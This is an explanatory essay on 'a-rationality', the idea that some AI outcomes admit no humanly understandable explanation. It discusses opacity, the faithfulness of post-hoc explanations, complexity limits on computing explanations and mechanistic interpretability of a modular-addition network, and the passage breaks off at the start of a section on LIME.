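# A-rationality: AI outcomes for which no humanly understandable explanation can be constructed afterwards

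## What a-rationality means and what would count as an explanation

An outcome is a-rational if nobody can construct an explanation afterwards that a person could follow and that is also true to how the outcome came about. The term is uncommon, and the few writers who use it mean different things by it. Suppose a doctor looks at a patient, has a bad feeling and orders a scan. If a colleague later asks her why, she can usually give reasons, such as the patient's grey skin and slow answers. If a neural network in the same hospital flags the same patient, its operators can print every multiplication and addition that led to the flag, but the printout won't contain a reason.

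The doctor's stated reasons may not be how she reached her decision. Clinical intuition is real, according to Gobet and Chassy's *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, and definitions of expert intuition usually include a lack of awareness of the processes involved. So the doctor may have put her reasons together only when her colleague asked, and people do sometimes sincerely invent reasons. Still, a colleague can check whether the skin was grey and dispute whether grey skin justifies a scan, while the printout gives no such reason to check or dispute.

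A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. Its input (a scan, say, as a long row of pixel brightnesses) passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed simple function to the sum and passes on the result. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is one more stored number. Engineers set the weights through training. They start with random weights, run the network on many examples with known answers, and use an automatic procedure to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this until the answers are good enough. Afterwards they can look up the exact value of every weight, but they usually don't know what any particular weight is for.

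### A method without a description

Füchslin and Flumini (2022), in *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, offer a definition made with such networks in mind. They start from the philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl, who held that a rational method must have a description that different people can share and discuss, that is complete and unambiguous, and that lets others reproduce the method and check it for logical coherence.

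By those marks a neural network does suspiciously well. Anyone who has the list of connections, weights and thresholds can rebuild the network exactly and get the same output from the same input. Füchslin and Flumini say openly that they want to rule this list out as a description, and so they put four narrower conditions in place of Ropohl's marks:

- R1: The description uses a public language with a well-defined syntax, and arranges its phrases in a definite structure, such as a sequence or a tree.
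- R2: That structure grows step by step, as specific rules apply again and again to simpler pieces already in place.
- R3: Anyone familiar enough with the system can verify that the syntax and the structure are correct.
- R4: The building blocks mean something in the subject matter, the structure shows which parts are assumptions and which are conclusions, and blocks and structure together completely fix the meaning of the whole.

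Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers passes this test easily. You divide the larger number by the smaller, replace the original pair with the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. Every phrase in that description is about numbers, so the same wording works whether the numbers are written in decimal or binary.

A list of weights fails R4. Füchslin and Flumini argue that this failure shows when the format of the input changes, as there is then no obvious way to adapt the network except to translate the new format back into the old one or train again. This is a rough test, since an engineer could handle a hospital's switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit by adjusting the first layer of weights with a line of algebra. Their argument about meaning is stronger, because a weight of 0.37 in the middle of the network does not obviously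 stand for anything about the patient.

Whether it really stands for nothing has to be investigated. Mechanistic interpretability research reconstructs a network's method from its weights and internal activity, which amounts to searching for parts that do carry meaning. Where the search succeeds, the network gains a second description, which may satisfy R4, while the weights stay the same. The difference between Füchslin and Flumini's two expansions of ARA therefore matters. They use both "arational description of abilities" and "arational realisation of abilities". In the first, "arational" applies to a particular text, such as the list of weights. The second is a much bigger claim, because it applies the word to the skill itself and means that no suitable text can be produced.

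A network can be arational without being irrational. Füchslin and Flumini take the standard textbook definition from Russell and Norvig, under which an agent is rational if it acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty. Irrationality is a shortfall in that performance, while arationality concerns how someone can describe the way the agent produces it. A network that reads scans very well can be both rational and arational, whereas a beginner who plays chess by three written rules and loses every game is neither rational nor arational. The distinction is useful because the question of description remains whichever definition of rationality one uses, and the definition is disputed. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) found several competing definitions in the field, which often leave it unclear what a rational agent is.

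Füchslin and Flumini think it is sufficient to explain how a machine-learning network learned its task, and desirable but optional to explain how it performs the task. They reason from arational skills such as riding a bicycle, where a parent who cannot say how to ride may still be able to explain how to learn. An explanation of the training may be enough for deciding whether to accept a tool, but it does little for a patient who wants to know why the network flagged her scan, since the same training produced the results of patients it did not flag.

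Their classification is also less convincing for game-playing programs. Near the end of the paper they count the programs that beat people at games as rational realisations, because the computations always refer to the world of the game and are easy to formalise. This reasoning suits a program that searches through legal moves by written rules, but it suits one that judges positions with a neural network much less well, because formal rules for the game do not give the network's weights a meaning.

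For judging outcomes, R1 to R4 are too lax in one respect and too strict in another. They set no limit on length, so a rule book of forty million lines could satisfy all four conditions even though no person could follow it. But "grey skin and slow answers" fails R4 because it is far from a complete description of how a doctor recognises an emergency, yet if it is true, most people would accept it as an explanation of why she ordered this scan. Füchslin and Flumini define a property of methods by the lack of a certain kind of description, whereas the a-rationality of an outcome depends on whether a person could follow some true account of it. The two overlap a great deal, but a method can fail their conditions and still produce a particular result that has a decent explanation.

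They ask, as the last of four questions for data science, whether a rational description always exists, but they do not answer. Perhaps an arational skill is only one that nobody has yet understood well enough, or perhaps some skills have no practically useful description because even an approximation would take an enormous set of rules. They give the example of ordinary language, where educated speakers very reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but every usable attempt to write down the rules has produced an approximation. They make a similar point about mathematicians, who find theorems in ways they cannot formalise.

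### Earlier uses of the word

The word "arational" was applied to people before it was applied to AI. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, used it in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). Gobet (2018) quotes the passage at length in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*. The brothers derive "rational" from the Latin *ratio*, reckoning, and define arational behaviour as "action without conscious analytic decomposition and recombination". In their account, competent people act rationally, while experts act arationally.

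The theory behind the remark describes five stages of skill, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate with driving in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver picks a plan and works out what it requires. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for the bend but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert slows down without having to decide. The theory was aimed at expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s whose builders interviewed specialists and coded the rules they gave. According to the Dreyfus brothers, there were no such rules to collect. An expert who has to state rules goes back to what he learned in school and remembers "rules he no longer uses".

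Their most striking evidence is an experiment by Stuart Dreyfus in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. The experiment tested only one player and was reported by proponents of the theory, but it suggests that strong play is possible with very little conscious calculation.

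Gobet objects that experts do calculate. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud, every transcript he published showed them searching ahead, including in a position that Gobet considers quite normal. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, call this a caricature of the theory. They say it has always allowed experts to deliberate when unsure, and claims only that they do not solve problems "when things are proceeding normally". Gobet answers that the book both affirms and denies that experts calculate in abnormal situations. He seems to be right about the transcripts. But de Groot's remark that most skills depend largely on a system of methods "that one cannot explicitly describe" matters more for a-rationality than this dispute does. Gobet quotes the remark with approval, and neither side denies it.

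In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse used the word "arational" in another sense, for actions like kicking a door in anger or gouging holes in a photograph of someone one hates. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, set out her three conditions for such actions. The person acts intentionally. She does not act for a reason, where a reason means a desire together with a belief that the action will serve it. And she would not have acted if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

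Michael Smith, defending the standard view that a desire and a belief explain every intentional action, replied that the missing belief is easy to supply. The widower who rolls about in his dead wife's clothes desires to roll about in them, and believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Smith conceded that this was "distinctly unsatisfying", and added the man's grief to make the account more illuminating. His first version has the correct form of an explanation and may well be true, but the listener learns almost nothing from it.

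The Dreyfus brothers' experts lack conscious analysis while they act, Hursthouse's door-kickers lack a reason, and Füchslin and Flumini's networks lack a description. An outcome reached without conscious analysis can still be explained later. A grandmaster who moves in five seconds can work out after the game what was good about the move, and sometimes what prompted it.

### How much "no explanation" claims

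Someone who calls an outcome inexplicable may mean that nobody has found an explanation, that no explanation exists that a person could understand, or that no explanation exists at all. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

The claim that nobody has found an explanation describes research to date. A list of failed attempts is enough to support it, but a later success could overturn it. Füchslin and Flumini raise this possibility when they wonder whether an arational skill is merely one that people have not yet understood.

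The claim "none that a person could take in" requires showing that even the shortest faithful account is too long or too tangled. Failing to find a short account does not show this. The claim also depends on who the person is and how much time they have, since a research team with a year can absorb an account that a patient with ten minutes cannot. Füchslin and Flumini's grammar example belongs at this level, and so does a-rationality as defined at the start, provided that "a person" means any person with reasonable help and patience.

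The claim that no explanation exists at all is hard to maintain about a computer, because the record of its arithmetic is a correct and complete account of what caused the output. The claim becomes plausible only if an explanation must include more than causes, for instance the meaningful building blocks of R4. Whether formal results about computation can establish either of the stronger claims is a separate question.

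### Opacity

Opacity is a broader and milder condition than a-rationality, though people often use the word for both. A system is opaque to somebody who cannot get at its workings, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or complexity. Some systems are black boxes simply because their developers claim them as trade secrets, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI*. A bank's confidential scorecard with ten rules is opaque to every customer until the bank publishes it. But a network may be no easier to explain after its owner has put all the weights online. Statistical tools can also be opaque to the scientists who use them without being a-rational. Füchslin and Flumini note that scientists constantly use such tools without understanding them in detail, and that this is harmless as long as they could understand them with enough effort and the people who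 built them already do.

Some definitions of opacity include a time limit. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber describes "Humphreys opacity" as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in a timely manner, the steps from a known input to a known good output. A process that is opaque in this sense when a decision is due may become clear days later. The post says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, in real time. It also says it is by no means obvious that they could always do so afterwards, and only this second point concerns a-rationality.

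Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) comes nearer to a-rationality. His term covers decisions in public life produced by processes that no one, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain. But few committee decisions can be fully explained either, and Marwala grants that human institutions have always been opaque. A partial explanation can still be a good one, so a-rationality requires more than the absence of a full explanation.

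### Three tests for an explanation

We can show that an outcome is not a-rational by producing an account of it. This will normally be a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a person, a separate method or the system itself produces after the outcome. Such accounts are easy to produce but not always good, and three tests distinguish the ways in which they can fail.

One test of an explanation is whether the people who need it can understand it and learn from it. Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank telling a customer that it turned down her loan because "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". She understands every word, and it may even be a reason why she has no loan, but often it will not do as an explanation. It has the same defect as Smith's first account of the widower. Besold and Uckelman describe an explanatory gap that remains even when engineers can reliably predict what the system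 will do. The full printout of the arithmetic also fails this test, because it contains too much detail for the reader to take in.

Another test is whether the account is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the outcome. Understandable accounts can be wholly unfaithful, and researchers have knowingly built systems that accept this risk. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a method that collects remarks in ordinary language, pairs them with a machine's situations and actions, and trains a network to translate those situations and actions into language. The output resembles what a human in control would most likely have said. It should give some insight into what the machine is doing, but it need not reflect the true decision process. The paper's hypothesis is that users will trust the machine more because of it. The Dreyfus brothers complain that something similar happens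 in court. A ballistics expert who knows from experience with thousands of bullets which gun fired this one has to talk about individual marks and rules instead, because the jury will not accept "I have seen a great many bullets" as a reason.

A post-hoc explanation can leave out steps and still be faithful, though the omissions make it harder to check. "The fire started because someone dropped a cigarette" leaves out almost all of the chemistry and may be exactly right. An explanation becomes unfaithful when it names a factor that did not contribute to the outcome, or omits one that largely produced it. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* reports a common complaint that post-hoc explanations cannot be truthful because they simplify massively instead of following the algorithm step by step. This complaint wrongly treats simplification as unfaithfulness,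 and would rule out nearly every post-hoc explanation.

The remaining test is whether the account gives reasons or only causes. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually moved someone to act, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who fears that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. His motivating reason is that he wants to know whether he is infected. This explains what he did but does not justify it, because his own doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk. Someone who praised John for helping the sick would be naming a good normative reason for giving blood, but would be wrong about why John gave it.

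In the scan example, "the final sum came to 0.91 and the threshold is 0.80" gives a cause of the flag but no reason for it. "There is a shadow on the left lung" gives a normative reason. If the shadow also pushed the sum over the threshold, it plays roughly the part that a motivating reason plays in a person. The match is only rough because a motivating reason belongs to someone with a point of view, and it is doubtful that the network has one. If a smudge in the corner of the image pushed the sum over instead, the sentence about the shadow is a rationalisation. It makes the flag look reasonable, and it may even be true of the patient, but it does not describe what produced the flag.

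Babic and colleagues think that most post-hoc explanations of complex models are presented as motivating reasons but are, at most, normative ones. They advise institutions to stop promising motivating reasons and to justify their models' decisions openly with normative ones. An institution should rely on a model that is reliable and justifiable even when no one can explain it, much as doctors relied on paracetamol for decades because it worked, while its mechanism remained partly unknown. This may well be the right policy for a hospital, but it doesn't make the flag any less a-rational, because everyone can have a sound justification for scanning the patient while nobody knows whether the shadow or the smudge caused the flag.

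## Whether an outcome can lack an explanation in principle

Proving that an outcome has no explanation would require ruling out every explanation a person could write, and nobody knows how to do that for a network with billions of weights. For some small functions the proof takes a few lines, but other functions that look just as hard to explain turn out to have easy explanations.

### A table filled by coin tosses

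Suppose a machine takes 20 yes-or-no answers about an applicant, written as 20 bits, and returns one bit, 1 for "accept" or 0 for "refuse". There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so a table with that many rows specifies the machine's every output. The builder chose each row's output by tossing a coin.

Almost certainly, no short rule could replace this table. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^1,048,576 different tables. A description typed into a computer is also a string of bits, and the number of strings of at most 10,000 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^10,000, which is just under 2^10,001. One description cannot pick out two different tables. The chance that the coins produced a table with such a short description is therefore below 2^10,001 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,038,575, a number with more than 312,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

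Ten thousand bits is about half a page of plain text. Raising the limit to a million bits, about 95% of the length of the table itself, still leaves the chance below 2^−48,575. The argument holds for any language that people fix in advance, however intelligent the reader is.

However, it applies to the table as a whole. A single refusal can still have a short, true account that anyone can follow: the applicant's answers lead to row 617,002, and the coin for that row came up tails. This account identifies what produced the refusal, but it contains no reason for refusing her, because there never was one, and it doesn't help predict what will happen to the next applicant.

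### Parity

Now suppose the machine returns 1 if the number of ones among the 20 bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Mathematicians call this function parity. Its table has as many rows as the previous one, but its rule fits on one line. Even so, the standard ways to explain a single outcome fail on this function.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) introduces three kinds of explanation with the example of a journal that lets a program reject papers. The editor can give an author a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. The editor can instead give a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as having more than ten pages and a font below 11 points. Or the editor can report how often the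 program accepts papers with a certain feature. Formally, a sufficient reason for an input x is a set of its bits such that every input that agrees with x on those bits gets the same output. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so only smaller ones are very informative.

With parity, no set of fewer than all 20 bits determines the outcome, because flipping any bit left open changes the parity. As long as at least one bit is open, exactly half of the possible inputs give a 1. The smallest change that alters the outcome is always one bit, but any of the 20 will do. Feature attribution, which has proven limits of its own, would give every bit the same share.

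The coin-toss table does slightly better than the one-line rule. For a typical row, you can leave at least one set of three bits open and the other 17 still determine the output, because the coins for the eight rows that differ only in those three bits happened to agree. (A row has about nine such sets of three on average, while fewer than one row in six has a set of four.) If we judged by the size of the smallest sufficient reason, coin tosses would therefore be more explicable than the one-line rule, which can't be right. The explanation "There were seven ones, and seven is odd" is short, faithful and easy to follow, even though it uses every bit of the input.

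### A network that adds by turning

Someone who programs a computer to calculate parity knows the rule beforehand. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had to learn its own rule. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add modulo 113. This means adding normally, then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as a clock does with 12. For example, 100 + 50 becomes 150 − 113 = 37.

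The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right while still doing badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking. By then the network had a working method that nobody had designed, stored somewhere in its more than 200,000 weights.

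The method treats addition as rotation. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, each step from one mark to the next is 360/113, or about 3.186 degrees. The number 100 becomes a turn of 318.58 degrees and 50 a turn of 159.29 degrees. Together they make 477.88 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.88 degrees, ending at mark 37. Because a full turn of 113 steps returns to the starting point, 113 doesn't have to be subtracted separately.

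A network does not store angles as such. It represents each position by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and then combines the coordinates of the two numbers by the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c from 0 to 112 a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for one step. The score is 1 if c is the correct sum and lower otherwise.

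On a single circle, wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five circles. Their frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, an increase of one moves the pointer by 14 marks instead of one. The candidate 45 is 8 too high, which moves the pointer 8 × 14 = 112 marks, one short of a full turn. It therefore scores 0.998 on this circle, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. But if we add the scores from all five circles with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

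Nanda and colleagues found this by noticing that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs ran from 0 to 112. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present where the numbers enter the network, and the later parts used five of those. In the main layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency.

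A neat formula can still be a rationalisation, so they tested whether it described what the network was doing by interfering with the network. When they replaced the activity of those 433 units with the values from the formulas, the measured error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. The scoring formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and the network works slightly better without the rest.

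They acknowledge that the network was small, had one simple task, and took a great deal of manual work to analyze. Their explanation also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks that do the same task, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, different training settings could lead to different mechanisms for the same sum. Still, the network's method isn't unique to one training run. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

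For several years, multiplication modulo a prime looked much harder to explain than addition. Networks learned it, but the Fourier transform showed every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that an explanation had existed all along, and that researchers had missed it because they used waves suited only to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, the pattern again comes down to a few frequencies, and the network converts multiplication into addition, as a table of logarithms does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 5 after subtracting 7.

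An outcome can also have too many explanations, which is a different problem from having none. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic gates and counted the circuits (sets of units and connections) that reproduce a gate perfectly, along with the valid interpretations of each circuit. The number of potential interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with its size. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, nobody can tell which is faithful.

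### Must a complete explanation be as large as the model?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions by advanced AI can have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He is mainly interested in superintelligent systems and accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is explicable, but his argument starts from ordinary neural networks. A decision may depend on billions of weights. An explanation that reports them all is just a copy of the model, and one that simplifies is no longer completely accurate.

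He gives the example of a mortgage network that looks at a hundred facts about an applicant. Listing all hundred, with their weights, would be of little use to her. Listing only the top one or two would leave out the rest, which also contributed and without which the decision might have been different. He then supports the dilemma with the counting argument. An explanation has to be shorter than the model while keeping all the relevant information, so explaining is a kind of lossless compression, and no such method can shorten every string.

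The counting argument correctly proves that some strings can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that the weights of any particular network are among them, since training doesn't choose weights at random. The modular-addition network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a page is enough to describe what they do. Yampolskiy's conclusion that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable" is too strong even for parity.

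The mortgage example also conflates contributing to a calculation with making a difference to its result. Suppose an applicant earns so little and owes so much that she would have been rejected whatever the other 98 facts were. Then "your income and your debts" is a sufficient reason in Barceló and colleagues' sense, and it is exactly true, even though the calculation used all hundred numbers. If different values for the other facts could have led to approval, the short answer is misleading, and Yampolskiy is right about that case. Finding out which case applies requires investigating the particular decision.

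An explanation is supposed to leave things out. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls Borges's story about an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire, which later generations found useless. Demichelis is pessimistic about networks and thinks that any shorter account of one will always be an interpretation with some ambiguity. Even so, a complete description of a network is a poor standard for judging a shorter one.

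Another of Yampolskiy's arguments treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, so he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a network's output results from a finite calculation, and a printout of that calculation proves that it produced that output. Gödel's theorem might matter for whether a decision was right, which is a question about normative reasons. Yampolskiy also conflates whether a decision was right with how it was made elsewhere, as when he says that a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This would justify the move without explaining how the program selected it.

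### Two kinds of opacity, and a deeper one

Yampolskiy's argument relies heavily on network size, which probably is what makes a network hard to understand. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it turns a given input into a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. People have attributed both kinds of opacity to five properties of modern networks: they are big, they work with continuous values, their outputs are not simple weighted sums, their inner values have no defined meaning, and they learn incrementally, from small batches of examples in a particular order.

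You can test each suspected cause of inference-opacity by adding it to a model that everybody finds clear, such as a short decision tree (a flowchart of questions). A tree that asks whether a patient's temperature is above 38.5 degrees uses a continuous value and stays clear. Income tax with a threshold is not a simple weighted sum, but taxpayers can understand it. A tree also stays clear if it uses a made-up quantity that combines two others, as body mass index combines height and weight. But nobody can follow a tree with a million questions. Size alone is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity, while none of the other features is enough on its own.

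Training-opacity has a different source, incremental learning, which is enough to produce it unless the procedure guarantees the same result whatever the order of the examples. Even a network with only two weights can be opaque in this way, because their values may depend on thousands of examples whose order nobody recorded. Size alone is not enough, since someone can usually work out from the data why a particular branch is in a decision tree, even an enormous one.

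*Practice Makes Human*, a chapter in a 2025 collection on Wittgenstein and AI, disputes the comparison with big trees. It points out that each step in a very large tree is easy to inspect, whereas changing one value in a network can affect millions of others. It concludes that humans essentially cannot know the function a network has learned. However, researchers recovered the function of the modular-addition network even though its weights depend on one another in the same way, so interdependence makes the work harder but not impossible.

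Inference-opacity concerns what experts can tell by inspecting a network, and Nanda and colleagues did much more than inspect theirs. They also reduced its training-opacity by tracking it through training. The network memorised its examples for about 1,400 passes, built the circular method alongside the memorised answers until about pass 9,400, and then shed the memorised answers. A-rationality depends on the length of the shortest faithful account, which can be very short even when the model is huge.

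In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Under shallow opacity, a bank could find out why its system refused a customer a credit card but doesn't tell the customer. Under standard opacity, the experts don't know either and couldn't find out "even after research". Under deep opacity, nobody can remove the obstacle to knowing, however good the experts and the algorithm are.

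This last kind sounds like a-rationality, but it concerns outcomes that are not yet known rather than outcomes that can't be explained. Müller is writing about privacy, and he asks, for example, whether anyone could identify the people in an anonymous dataset, or what information the data might yield. Analysts can find out what one method extracts from one dataset, but not what future methods will extract or what will emerge when someone combines the data with another set. So a person who agrees to the use of her data cannot really know what she has agreed to. This is a serious problem, and it would remain even if the rule applied to the data were perfectly clear.

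Müller's standard opacity is closer to the subject. If experts could not know how a network works even after research, its outcomes might well be a-rational. But his evidence for this is mostly that programmers do not yet know how the patterns came about, which supports a much weaker claim. Müller also holds that someone who asks why a system refused her wants a justification in terms of reasons, not only causes, and that people can fairly demand only "justification to an extent". By that standard, neither people nor machines have to be completely transparent.

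### How hard explanations are to compute

Even where an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Barceló and colleagues turned the explanations from the rejected-paper example into exact computational problems and studied how the effort of solving them grows with the size of the model. They considered three types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; single-layer networks, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and multilayer networks.

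| Question about the model | Decision diagrams | Single-layer networks | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change to at most k bits alter this output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k bits or fewer settle this output? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of bits settle the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
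| With some bits fixed, how many inputs get a 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case, and most experts believe that there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, the quick check applies to the answer "no". For example, one input that agrees on the chosen bits but gets a different output refutes the claim that those bits determine the output. Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete counting problems are even harder than those.

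Multilayer networks come out worst or joint worst on every question, which agrees with the common view that they are the hardest to interpret. The comparison between the simpler models is less clear, because finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard for a decision diagram but easy for a single-layer network. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. The coNP-complete entry matters most for faithfulness, because there may be no practical way to confirm that a short reason given for a network's output really settles that output.

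The later paper *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) asks whether a set of features settles the output for all inputs, not just for one. It proves that this question is coNP-hard even for single-layer networks, for which the question about one input was easy. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that only have to hold for the kind of input the model was meant for. If a multilayer network is part of the problem, it still determines the overall difficulty, because such a network can imitate any circuit of logic gates without becoming much larger. Researchers have since extended the theory to the search for circuits inside networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the computational complexity of this search, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automating it with provable guarantees.

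None of the hardness proofs in the table shows that an explanation is missing. Every output of these models has at least one sufficient reason, its whole input, and the shortest one may be very short but hard to find. The proofs also concern the worst case as models grow. If a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, an ordinary computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations in moments. Barceló and colleagues test whether one formal notion of interpretability agrees with what people already believe, and they do not claim that it is the right notion. Parity shows how far smallest sufficient reasons can be from what a person finds easy to follow.

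### Questions that may have no answer

Some philosophers who draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein think that the search for explanations rests partly on a mistake about what there is to find. Ground (2025), in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, imagines asking a company why its system refused him a credit card and being told that he failed to meet criteria A, B and C. This answer is true if the system is an old-fashioned program with written rules, since some variable in it stands for a fact about him and a patient person could carry out the same steps with pebbles. But it is false of the image-recognising networks he has in mind. We can describe their weights and training, but in some senses of "why" no answer is available, because of what such a system is. He thinks Wittgensteinians should be "intensely relaxed" about this.

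Füchslin and Flumini similarly complain that a list of weights has no meaning in the subject matter, but they leave open whether a better description might exist. Ground rules one out, which is risky given the modular-addition network. That network belongs to a different family from Ground's, but it also consists of trained weights that nobody gave a meaning. Some of its inner values nevertheless stand for facts about the input, namely the positions of the two numbers on five circles. We would have to examine a particular image network to find out whether its inner values stand for anything.

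Demichelis reaches a related view from Wittgenstein's account of language. According to Wittgenstein, we learn words from examples of their use, and no list of rules completely fixes how to apply them, since every rule would need a further rule for its own application. Engineers adopted neural networks because they could not write down the rules for recognising a cat. They gave the machine examples and asked for good results, so Demichelis argues that it makes no sense to then demand the rule by which it labels one thing a cat and another a dog.

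This argument is persuasive about the word "cat", for which people can't state the rule either. But a system trained on examples can still contain a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on examples, and it learned a rule that fits on a page. Demichelis himself mentions an image system that mistook snowy landscapes for wolves because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, which is a perfectly good explanation of why it answered "wolf".

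According to a post in Communications of the ACM, deep learning is a "white box" because we know exactly how it works, and it looks mysterious only because we can't force its results into our familiar concepts. We do know how the arithmetic works, but the refused customer asked for an explanation in familiar concepts.

Whether the answers exist is a separate question from how relaxed anyone should be about lacking them. *Practice Makes Human* treats the lack of access as a problem with practical and ethical consequences, because people rely on these systems for high-stakes decisions. Demichelis agrees with Ground that some why-questions make no sense, but insists that developers still owe the public an effort to interpret their systems, which have discriminated against people already exposed to injustice. He warns that highly theoretical discussion too often hides bad faith or laziness. A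 company could benefit from the philosophical claim that its customers' questions have no answers.

### How much the arguments support

The strongest claim is that no explanation exists at all. The printout of the arithmetic is a counterexample, unless an explanation must contain a reason. If it must, the claim is clearly true of the coin-toss table, and the table's builder knows why. Ground's argument would extend the claim to trained networks, but only if their inner values stand for nothing.

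The counting argument shows that nearly all functions lack a general account that a person could take in. It is much harder to show that a given network computes one of these functions. No general procedure can compute the length of an object's shortest description, so even someone with the function's complete table could not usually confirm that no short rule generates it. Networks that do well on new cases must also have picked up some regularity, unlike the coin-toss table, in which some rows cannot be used to predict the others. But no theorem excludes a regularity that takes forty million rules to state.

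For today's large networks, the arguments therefore support only the weakest of the three claims, that nobody has yet found an explanation for most of what they do. Researchers who trace the computations inside language models have begun to find partial explanations. For modular multiplication, a better choice of waves supplied an explanation that had seemed to be missing.

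## A refused loan explained by a simpler model

A lender that owes a customer an explanation this week is much more likely to feed its network altered applications and draw conclusions from the scores than to take the network apart, as Nanda and colleagues did with one trained on modular addition. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all work roughly this way. A very small invented lender can show what each method gets right and wrong.

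The lender's model uses two facts about an applicant, her income and the length of her employment, and rates each as low or high. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

| | Short employment | Long employment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Dana has a low income and short employment, so she scores 0.2 and the lender refuses her. The table shows that the lender approves only people with both a high income and long employment, and Dana has neither. This explanation is faithful and anyone can follow it, so her refusal isn't a-rational. Real lenders can't usually read the explanation off a table, because 20 yes-or-no facts already need more than a million rows. Here we know the correct explanation, so we can check the three methods against it.

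### LIME

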